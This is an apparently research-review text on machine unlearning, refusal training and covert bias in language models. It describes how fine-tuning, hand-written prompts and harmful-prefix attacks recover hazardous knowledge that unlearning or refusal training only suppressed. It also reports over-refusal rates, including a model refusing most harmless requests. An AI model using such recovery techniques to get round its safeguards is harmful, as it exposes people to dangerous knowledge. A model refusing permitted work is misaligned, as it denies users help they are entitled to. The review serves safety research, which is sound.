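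Deeb and Roger also checked the retraining test on a model in which the facts were certain to be present. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, to 98 percent accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, while protecting other invented birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82 percent on the protected ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the first group to 83 percent. The test can therefore uncover facts even when unlearning suppresses some birthdays and not others of the same kind.

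The test could still miss facts that a method had hidden separately, for instance each in a different layer, because training on one would not expose the others. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence of removal than a high rate is of suppression. The test also does not work for a skill such as programming, which cannot be divided into independent facts.

Deeb and Roger recommend that developers say whether a method aims to remove information or to make it harder to reach, and that those who claim removal try to recover the information. Researchers still often compare methods by WMDP accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method gives lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU in two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Those figures cannot show which method leaves less knowledge in the weights, because RMU also produced low scores when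 much of the knowledge could still be recovered.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results differed for facts the model had learned recently. In the main version of the birthday experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on invented names and birth years before unlearning them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

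That is about as low as the rate could go. The original model cannot have scored more than 100 percent, so the unlearned models must have scored less than 35. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2 percent. The margins of error were up to 5.5 points, so the test could not distinguish these two methods from real removal.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. RMU may have done worse because it scrambles intermediate representations, whereas the other two methods act on the answer that fine-tuning has just taught. An earlier version of the preprint also reported recovery for this dataset. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some people appeared more than once with different birthdays. Correcting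 this changed the result.

The finding matters for benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test whether it has unlearned them, because a method might pass one and still fail on knowledge from pre-training. But the finding comes from a single dataset. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, and other researchers have recovered some answers about them after unlearning with gradient ascent.

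### Why the probes missed it

Li and colleagues' probes and Deeb and Roger's retraining gave opposite results for RMU because a probe tests the representations that a model computes with its current weights, while retraining changes those weights. RMU makes the representations meaningless as soon as a hazardous subject comes up, so the later layers never compute the answer and the probe finds nothing. But the weights of those later layers are unchanged, so once retraining on *T* has stopped the scrambling, the rest of the network can presumably process the question much as it did before.

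A failed probe therefore shows that an answer is missing from the representations, but the answer can still be in the weights. The result is reassuring if people can see the representations but cannot change the model. It provides very little assurance about an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

The distinction also bears on the September 2026 paper in which Dingeto classed unlearning as erasure. He contrasts erasure with concealment, in which a prompt, password or trigger can still bring the answer out. His evidence comes from a method based on a forensic test, which checks whether a suspect reacts to the true detail of a crime when it appears among plausible decoys. For questions the model can answer, he takes its representation at the end of each option and averages the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones to get a direction.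 On a new question, he takes the model to recognise the option whose representation lies furthest along that direction.

The readout picked the correct option 93 percent of the time in a model that answered properly only after a password, and 90 percent of the time in one altered by circuit breaking, a method that diverts the representations of harmful text. After RMU, the readout's accuracy on Gemma 2 fell from 85 to 39 percent, compared with 35 percent on questions the model had never been able to answer. When Dingeto applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, accuracy fell to 34 percent in cybersecurity and from 91 to 68 percent in biology. These figures show that RMU and circuit breaking affect a model's representations differently.

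Dingeto's results are weaker grounds for saying that RMU erases knowledge. The readout looks at representations, which RMU is trained to disrupt. Its accuracy fell from 91 to 46 percent in an RMU version of Zephyr, yet Deeb and Roger restored most of the knowledge in an RMU version of the same model by retraining it. Dingeto's criterion concerns only recovery with fixed weights, but his classification of RMU is doubtful even by that standard. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people obtained answers from RMU models with hand-written prompts, although many automated attacks had failed. If a prompt can recover the answers, the knowledge is concealed by Dingeto's own definition. His clearest evidence that the effect is confined to the chosen subject also comes from a single RMU run.

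### Filtering the pre-training data

A developer can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge by never training the model on hazardous material. Li and colleagues had objected that an attacker could put the information back by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger thought it impractical to filter the large pre-training datasets and repeat pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues measured how serious both objections were.

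*Deep Ignorance* trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to the WMDP biology questions. The filter first looked for terms from a blocklist that another language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant papers. Over 90 percent of documents passed this stage. The strictest version discarded the rest, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version sent flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier and discarded about half as many there. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but it does nothing for a model that already exists.

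The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, to reduce the effect of guessing strategies. In another version of the test, the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models performed at chance on this version, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Then they tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from the same biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. Unlike most relearning experiments, this comparison includes a model that had little or none of the content to begin with, so it shows how slowly such a model learns the material from new text.

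A second comparison provides stronger evidence. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not improve on the biology questions, so the text had evidently not taught them the answers. A model that had seen the biology documents and then undergone circuit breaking quickly regained its performance on the questions after fine-tuning on the same text, so the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

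O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more with little extra effort, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data on truly dangerous subjects, but did not test this. Their models were small and weak by current standards. Even without filtering, they scored only about 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology questions. Larger models might infer more from what the filter lets through.

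A filtered model can still use information that somebody else supplies. When the team put the abstract of a biology paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstract with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tried. A model that never had the knowledge can still read, so these results don't show that removal failed, but they do mean that removing knowledge will not stop every misuse. Filtering also appears to work less well for toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such tendencies, unlike the biology knowledge, don't depend on precise facts from a small share of the documents.

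### Distilling an unlearned model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a method called UNDO for models that already exist. It uses distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. UNDO first suppresses the unwanted knowledge in the teacher with an existing method such as RMU, then trains a student whose weights have been partly overwritten with noise. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, it should acquire the teacher's general abilities without the suppressed knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights.

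In an experiment on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, UNDO made RMU and another suppression method more resistant to relearning the WMDP material. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. The Gemma model was larger than that, but their caution about scale is fair. The Gemma student scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU on average. Distillation also takes considerably more compute than unlearning by fine-tuning alone, but if a developer already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, suppressing the knowledge beforehand adds little.

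## Capabilities behind refusals

Researchers proposed unlearning as a successor to refusal training, a much more common safeguard. In its account of GPT-4, OpenAI claimed only to have made harmful answers rarer and harder to get.

### How refusal training works

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each and trains the model to make those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chat model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Preference optimisation trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a second model. All three methods assess only responses, so a model that can still work out a harmful answer but hardly ever gives it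 scores as well as one that can't.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes models that, after ordinary RLHF, could still give advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocuous requests. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 itself use a written rubric to classify responses as proper refusals, evasive refusals, disallowed content or safe answers. OpenAI used these grades to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An early version had declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested duty-free shops.

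### What its developers claimed

OpenAI reported that its safety measures had reduced GPT-4's tendency to respond to disallowed requests by 82 percent compared with GPT-3.5. The figure compares two models, so it does not isolate the effect of refusal training, and it measures only what the models wrote. OpenAI added that it was "still possible" to make GPT-4 behave badly, and that monitoring for abuse should complement the training. To show the improvement, it printed responses from an early version and the released version to a question about making a dangerous chemical at home. The early version gave the steps, which OpenAI redacted, and the released version apologised and declined.

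Some evidence also suggests that safety training did not make GPT-4 less capable. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) compares an early version with the released one, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further for helpfulness and harmlessness. The released version completed a few more tasks in a pilot set relevant to whether a model could operate and spread without human help. The comparison is rough, and the helpfulness training may account for the gain.

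Some researchers did hope for removal. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that fine-tuning should "ideally" make a model forget undesirable knowledge and capabilities. But it describes fine-tuning's ability to do this as an open question, and calls it unsurprising that models keep much of what they learned in pre-training.

GPT-4's case therefore differs from that of the Harry Potter model, whose developers did claim erasure. Finding a hidden ability behind GPT-4's refusals would contradict anyone who took the refusals for ignorance, but not OpenAI. There is little evidence that people made this mistake. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) accuse cybersecurity agencies in Germany, the United States and allied countries of treating alignment as something a model either has or lacks. Their evidence is that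 the agencies recommend this kind of training as a defence, but an agency can do that without believing that the training deletes anything.

### A wrapper over an old ability

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model could do before fine-tuning, so it is hard for them to tell whether fine-tuning has deleted an ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by using small models with known abilities. They considered whether fine-tuning adds a small transformation to an existing ability, deletes the ability, or makes more use of a different one.

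Their main task was counting letters. They used Tracr, a tool that converts a simple program directly into a network's weights, to build a model that counted the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, on strings in which the b's outnumbered the a's by a constant *q*. The model could get every such string right without learning to count b's at all:

number of b's = number of a's + *q*

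Suppose *q* is 1. A model that counts the a's and adds *q* correctly answers 4 when given three a's and four b's, but it also answers 4 when given three a's and six b's. The fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the old ability and *g* is the step that adds *q*. Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model's attention, which shows the letters it draws on, still went to the a's.

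The researchers repeated the experiment with a small network that had learned to count from examples. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting questions in pre-training were about a's, so the network had little chance to learn to count b's before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the researchers looked for the neurons whose deletion most improved the network's counting of a's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the network worse at its new task. Deletion could not have restored an ability that fine-tuning had destroyed. In most conditions, linear probes could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network about as well as from the original. The exception was a network that had seen few questions about b's in pre-training and was then fine-tuned at a higher learning rate.

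The last test was to train the network to count a's again. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the other task, networks that had seen enough questions about b's in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had seen very few took about 3,000. A network that had learned to count b's from the start and had never counted a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old ability evidently helped, but it helped least in the networks that had seen very few questions about b's, where pruning had given the clearest evidence of a wrapper.

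Jain and colleagues also tested suppression on ordinary English. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a twist. When they only filtered twists out of the fine-tuning data, between 44 and 69 percent of the models' stories still had one. Adding a form of randomisation reduced the share to 12 percent, the same as in a model that had never been trained on stories with twists. Because the two rates matched, the speed at which one model relearned to write twists could be compared with the speed at which the other learned to.

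| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models were faster at first, but the sample was probably small. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so 44 percent against 31 may mean seven stories against five, out of sixteen. The loss curves are better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the suppressed models' error on stories with twists fell to a level the comparison models never reached.

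These experiments show that fine-tuning can leave an ability almost untouched while hiding it from anyone who looks only at the output. They do not show how often this happens in large models. Jain and colleagues built the shortcut into the counting data, and the compiled model's attention did change when there was no shortcut and the learning rate was higher. They also call their definition of an ability, which requires perfect performance, an idealisation. But developers normally fine-tune large models at a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than in pre-training, and low learning rates best preserved the old ability in these experiments. The researchers concluded that the field needs methods that delete unsafe capabilities.

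### Separating safe from unsafe requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used a task that resembles learning to refuse more closely than learning to count a different letter does. Each artificial request combines a task with an object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are both safe, so neither the task nor the object alone determines whether a request is safe. The model learned to carry out safe requests and to give unsafe ones a blank response, which stood in for a refusal.

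The team compared three training methods. Write ℓ(*r*) for the model's loss on a response *r*, which is high when the model finds the response improbable, and ℓ₀(*r*) for the loss before safety training. For an unsafe request, the methods are:

- supervised fine-tuning: minimise ℓ(refusal)
- unlearning: minimise ℓ(refusal) − γℓ(harmful answer)
- direct preference optimisation: maximise log σ(β[ℓ₀(refusal) − ℓ(refusal)] − γ[ℓ₀(harmful answer) − ℓ(harmful answer)])

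Here β and γ are settings, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The last method rewards the model for making refusals more probable, and harmful answers less probable, than they were at the start.

All three methods produced the same kind of change. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, which training changes to *W* + Δ*W*. Δ*W* had almost no effect on safe requests, but on unsafe ones it produced an output in directions that *W* hardly used. In an invented example with two coordinates, *W* keeps the first coordinate of an input and discards the second, while Δ*W* ignores the first and multiplies the second by 5. A safe input (1, 0) gives (1, 0) before and after training. An unsafe input (1, 1) gives (1, 0) before training and (1, 5) afterwards. The 5 can trigger a refusal in later layers, but the layer still computes the 1 as before.

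After training, the model's representations of safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. A single direction accounted for about 62 percent of the variation among unsafe requests, compared with 12 percent among safe ones. Unlearning and preference optimisation separated the clusters more widely than supervised fine-tuning did. Adding a larger multiple of Δ*W*, the change in weights from training, strengthened refusals without reducing performance on safe requests. When an unsafe request bypassed the training, its representation resembled that of a safe one and Δ*W* barely affected it.

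The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. This extends the result beyond artificial data, but they compared each pre-trained model with its released chat version. The two differ in everything Meta did to make the model follow instructions, as well as in safety training.

### The first few tokens

A refusal is usually recognizable from its opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also measured how much safety training had changed the model at each later point in a response.

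For each instruction they obtained a harmful answer, then compared the chat model with the pre-trained model as each predicted the next token of that answer. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the chat model and the pre-trained model give to a token *v*, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

The sum runs over all tokens, and *D* is zero if the predictions are identical. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, *D* was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

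Changing how a model starts its answers is enough to make harmful answers rare. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, a 0.9 chance of finishing. The chance of the whole answer is 0.45. If training reduces the chance of starting to 0.001, the chance of the whole answer falls to 0.0009, even though the chance of finishing is still 0.9. The team also tested the effect of the opening by supplying one to models with no safety training. The pre-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

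Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data are responsible. People who write example refusals don't begin by answering the question and then change their minds. In RLHF the model learns from its own responses, and once those responses always open with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

To fix this, they supplied the missing examples. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time from the start and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Before this training, when a response began harmfully, the model went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1 to 57.0 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening. Afterwards it did so in 2.8 to 4.5 percent. Two other kinds of attack also became less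 effective, though one still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases. The model's score on general-knowledge questions did not fall.

The remedy extends suppression further into the response, but nothing in these results suggests that it removes the knowledge. Further training can bring suppressed answers back, and the improved model resisted this only slightly better. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a second remedy for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. In all their tests on two models, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 11 percent. The models learned most of the customers' tasks about as well as without the limit, but Llama 2 scored about four points lower on school mathematics.

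Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, offer a different explanation for the shallowness. A language model predicts each token from those before it, so whatever affects an early token also affects every later prediction. They argue that the weights behind early tokens therefore receive a strong training signal, which weakens later in the response. As a sign of incomplete training, they counted the tokens to which the pre-trained model assigned a higher probability than the chat model did. In harmful contexts there were about 45 of these tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, near the start of the response and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

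The count is an ambiguous measure. It is highest near the start, where safety training changed the model most, and Bach and colleagues have to attribute it to conflict between the two models' preferences there and to weak training later. They also compared the pre-trained Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the release rather than the safety training. Penalising the tokens they had identified cut the success rate of one attack from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Scores on six of nine other tests rose slightly, and the largest loss was 4.7 points, on a test about toxic language. But a version built into training did only slightly better than Qi and colleagues' method on a similar attack, which succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against 0.8 percent with theirs. Since their method changes only the training examples, missing examples probably explain much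 of the shallowness.

### Three training methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether refusal training produces the same thin layer regardless of method. They trained three pre-trained models of eight or nine billion parameters in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding, and a preference method called ORPO.

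The first figure in each cell below is the share of harmful requests that got past the model's defences. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5%, 6.0% | 34.3%, 59.6% | 6.7%, 42.8% | 1.2%, 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1%, 0.4% | 31.0%, 36.0% | 7.9%, 0.8% | 0.0%, 31.6% |
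| Qwen3 8B | 33.3%, 17.2% | 7.4%, 62.4% | 4.3%, 24.0% | 3.8%, 32.0% |

At each layer, the team subtracted the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning also made the direction grow gradually through the network, whereas with the other methods it peaked in the middle layers.

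In Llama, the parts of the network that mattered most also changed with the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect came from one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After training with reasoning, it came from a component that processes each token separately, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several components of this second kind. In Qwen, these components dominated after every method tested, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the training.

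ORPO differed from the supervised methods in its training data as well as its training method, although Nguyen and colleagues present the comparison as varying only the method. The supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety data. This may help explain why ORPO blocked so many harmful requests and refused so many harmless ones. The measurements were also somewhat unstable. When the team ran the same Gemma model twice under the same conditions, it switched between refusing and complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

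In one of their experiments, they added the refusal direction to the models' representations to strengthen refusals. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed about the same in Gemma but fell in Llama from around 30 percent to between 0 and 4 percent. The drop suggests that refusal shares some machinery with general knowledge rather than being a separate wrapper around it, though the same addition may simply disturb one model more than another. None of these tests measured whether the models had kept their harmful knowledge, so the differences concern how each model refuses, not how much it could still reveal.

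### Refusals before refusal training

The table also shows that models can refuse requests before any refusal training. Before Nguyen and colleagues trained it, Qwen3 already refused 17.2 percent of the harmless requests and two thirds of the harmful ones. Pre-trained models predict how a text is likely to continue, and ordinary text contains many examples of people saying they cannot help. Newer models may also have seen instruction data or chatbot-written text during pre-training, which could explain why Qwen3 refused so much more often than Gemma 2.

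Refusal training must therefore partly strengthen a habit learned in pre-training. The pre-trained Llama 2 could continue from "I apologize, but I cannot" without any safety training. But refusal training also does more than this, because all three of Nguyen and colleagues' methods moved the refusal direction away from the one in the pre-trained model.

In tests for hidden abilities, a refusal from a pre-trained model is therefore no better evidence of ignorance than one from a chat model. Refusals by pre-trained models also make it easy to overstate the effect of safety training. If a chat model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests but the pre-trained model already refused half of them, safety training accounts for only part of that rate.

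### Knowledge with legitimate uses

A developer who could remove the knowledge behind a refusal might still want to keep it for legitimate uses. In an example from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a user asks the model, as an expert penetration tester (someone who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), to list the vulnerabilities in a piece of code. GPT-4 points out weak password protection and a way to tamper with database queries. The same list would help an attacker. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests but kept its ability to answer the penetration tester's request.

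Removal takes knowledge away from every user, so it cannot distinguish between them. RMU, for instance, also damaged models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Refusals cause problems too. The supervised version of Llama refused 59.6 percent of harmless requests, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work that found over-refusal in defensive tasks such as analysing malware. But a developer can correct excessive refusals with more training, without having to teach the model lost knowledge again.

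For knowledge of this kind, which has legitimate uses, suppression can be the intended result, provided the developer keeps control of the weights and describes the safeguard accurately. Suppressing prejudice with the same kind of training is harder to defend on these grounds, because prejudice has no legitimate use.

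## Covert prejudice in language models trained not to express it

Companies train chat models to avoid racist and sexist statements much as they train them to refuse dangerous requests. On the usual tests, this works well. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, ran GPT-4 on three standard benchmarks and found little or no bias. One benchmark includes questions that can't be answered from the prompt, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough. In 98 percent of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information.

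Benchmarks like this measure overt (explicit) bias, which a model shows when a prompt names a group and asks directly about it. Covert (implicit) bias shows up when the prompt only hints at the group, or names it in a task that seems to be about something else. Researchers can test for covert bias with the lowest of the three levels of access, where they see only the model's outputs.

### The same message in two dialects

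*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The study used tweets instead of recordings, and no prompt mentioned race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". A second set used unrelated tweets in each dialect, because in real life topics vary with dialect too. The two sets gave similar results, which the paper combines.

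A typical prompt began "a person who says", quoted the tweet and ended "tends to be". The team then measured the probability *P* that the model gave to an adjective *x* as the next word. For the paired tweets, the association of *x* with African American English is the average over all pairs of

log [*P*(*x* after the African American English version) / *P*(*x* after the standard version)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after one version and 0.001 after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

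The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words for ethnic groups. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. The models' top adjectives were less favourable than those in any of the human studies. But when the prompt named race instead of quoting a tweet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

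Hofmann and colleagues also used the tweets to test the models' decisions about jobs and criminal cases. The models gave occupations slightly lower probabilities after African American English than after standard English, and the jobs they associated most with African American English tended to be less prestigious. In imaginary trials where the defendant's only statement was a tweet, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. The team left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, so the experiment doesn't show how much dialect would matter in a full case file or job application.

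### What human feedback changed

The team compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did, to see what that training does. In the table, strength is the average association of the 1933 stereotypes minus the average for the other adjectives. Favourability is the average rating of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
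| Strength, overt | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Strength, covert | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, overt | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favourability, covert | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. According to the paper's discussion section, models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 could easily be chance. In the favourability scores, the gap was 1.37 points in GPT-3 and 2.08 in GPT-3.5, so about two thirds of it predates the feedback. The comparison also depends on human feedback being the only relevant difference between the two models, which outsiders cannot check.

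Larger models didn't solve the problem either. They processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

### Word associations and decisions

Bai and colleagues based their first test on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, women's names share a response key with family words or with career words. A model has no comparable reaction time, so their version gives it a list of words and tells it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

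(share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype) − 1

A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. In one run on school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it paired "black" with all eight negative words and "white" with all eight positive ones, for a score of 1.

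In the second test, the model makes a decision. In one version, it writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommends who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Each test found bias on 19 of the 21, though the decisions were less biased than the word associations. The models refused a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

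GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers described one person and asked a yes-or-no question about them than when they asked it to compare people. Hiring software that looks fair when it assesses applicants one at a time may therefore not be fair when it ranks them.

The paper also reports that word associations predict decisions in GPT-4. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 could refer to its own word pairings when it made the decision. Some of the correlation may come from GPT-4 staying consistent with what it had just written. The two tasks also closely match in content, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic.

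### Results on later models

Companies have since replaced the models in both papers, but researchers have found covert bias in later models too. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated tweets in African American English more negatively, and the gap was wider when they rated both versions of a tweet together.

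Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's result, but the two studies' overt conditions differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and still gave the model a tweet to judge. Training that makes a model describe Black people favorably in general evidently doesn't make it rate their dialect fairly, even when the prompt names the dialect.

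In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai's word test on models from four companies, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They used the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, so the averages below probably overstate bias across stereotypes in general.

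| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures come from two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude figures come from one model with reasoning switched off and on. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so its lower score with reasoning on cannot mean that the stereotypes had been removed from the weights.

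Apsel and Jones then tested the models on words without a social meaning. People rate "restore" and "cause" as neutral, but "restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly change how the models paired such words, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from the models' earlier training, and that it might do so by suppressing a stereotyped first answer. They add that a reasoning model might still have biases that this test no longer detects.

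A follow-up question can also expose the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) notes that researchers call the bias in Bai's test implicit partly because the model is allowed to write only the word pairs. When asked about its answers afterwards, ChatGPT immediately identified the bias. Bai and colleagues, however, had found that GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias in its own responses, so the outcome may depend on the model or the wording of the question.

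### What the word test measures

Psychologists disagree about what the Implicit Association Test measures, even in people. Some think it reveals unconscious prejudice. Others think it mostly reflects which ideas a person has often encountered together, a view Apsel and Jones favour. The second interpretation fits language models, which learn from which words occur together, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how a model will treat anyone.

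Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly, but write that GPT-4's association of "black" with negative words is more extreme than people's. The test given to models can exaggerate a weak preference. If a model gives "Ben" a 51 percent probability after every office word, gives "Julia" the same probability after every family word, and always writes the more probable name, it will score 1.

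A more serious problem with the racial results, which were the strongest in Bai's study, is that "black" and "white" are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), with Hofmann and Bai among its co-authors, compared the pre-trained Llama 3 70B with its released chat version. It measured overt bias as the share of prompts on which the model agreed with a racial stereotype, and covert bias as the share on which it linked "black" rather than "white" to negative words, guilt or weapons. A covert score of 50 percent would be neutral.

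| Prompt | Pre-trained model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Covert, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, the chat model scored 93.6 percent, close to the earlier 91.4 percent. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it scored 38.5 percent, a slight bias in the other direction. The earlier score may therefore have little to do with how the model judges Black people, since revolvers are often black and English has many phrases in which black means bad.

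Sun and colleagues read the result differently, arguing that training against racism works only when the model recognises that a prompt concerns race, which the chat model tends not to do when the wording is ambiguous. To test this, they replaced the representations of "black" and "white" in the smaller Llama 3 8B with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Covert bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Adding race to the representations thus made the answers less biased, whereas adversarial censoring had tried to keep it out. The experiment supports their account, but the replacement would also have lowered the score if the original answers had been about colours, though that would less easily explain the 71.2 percent that remained.

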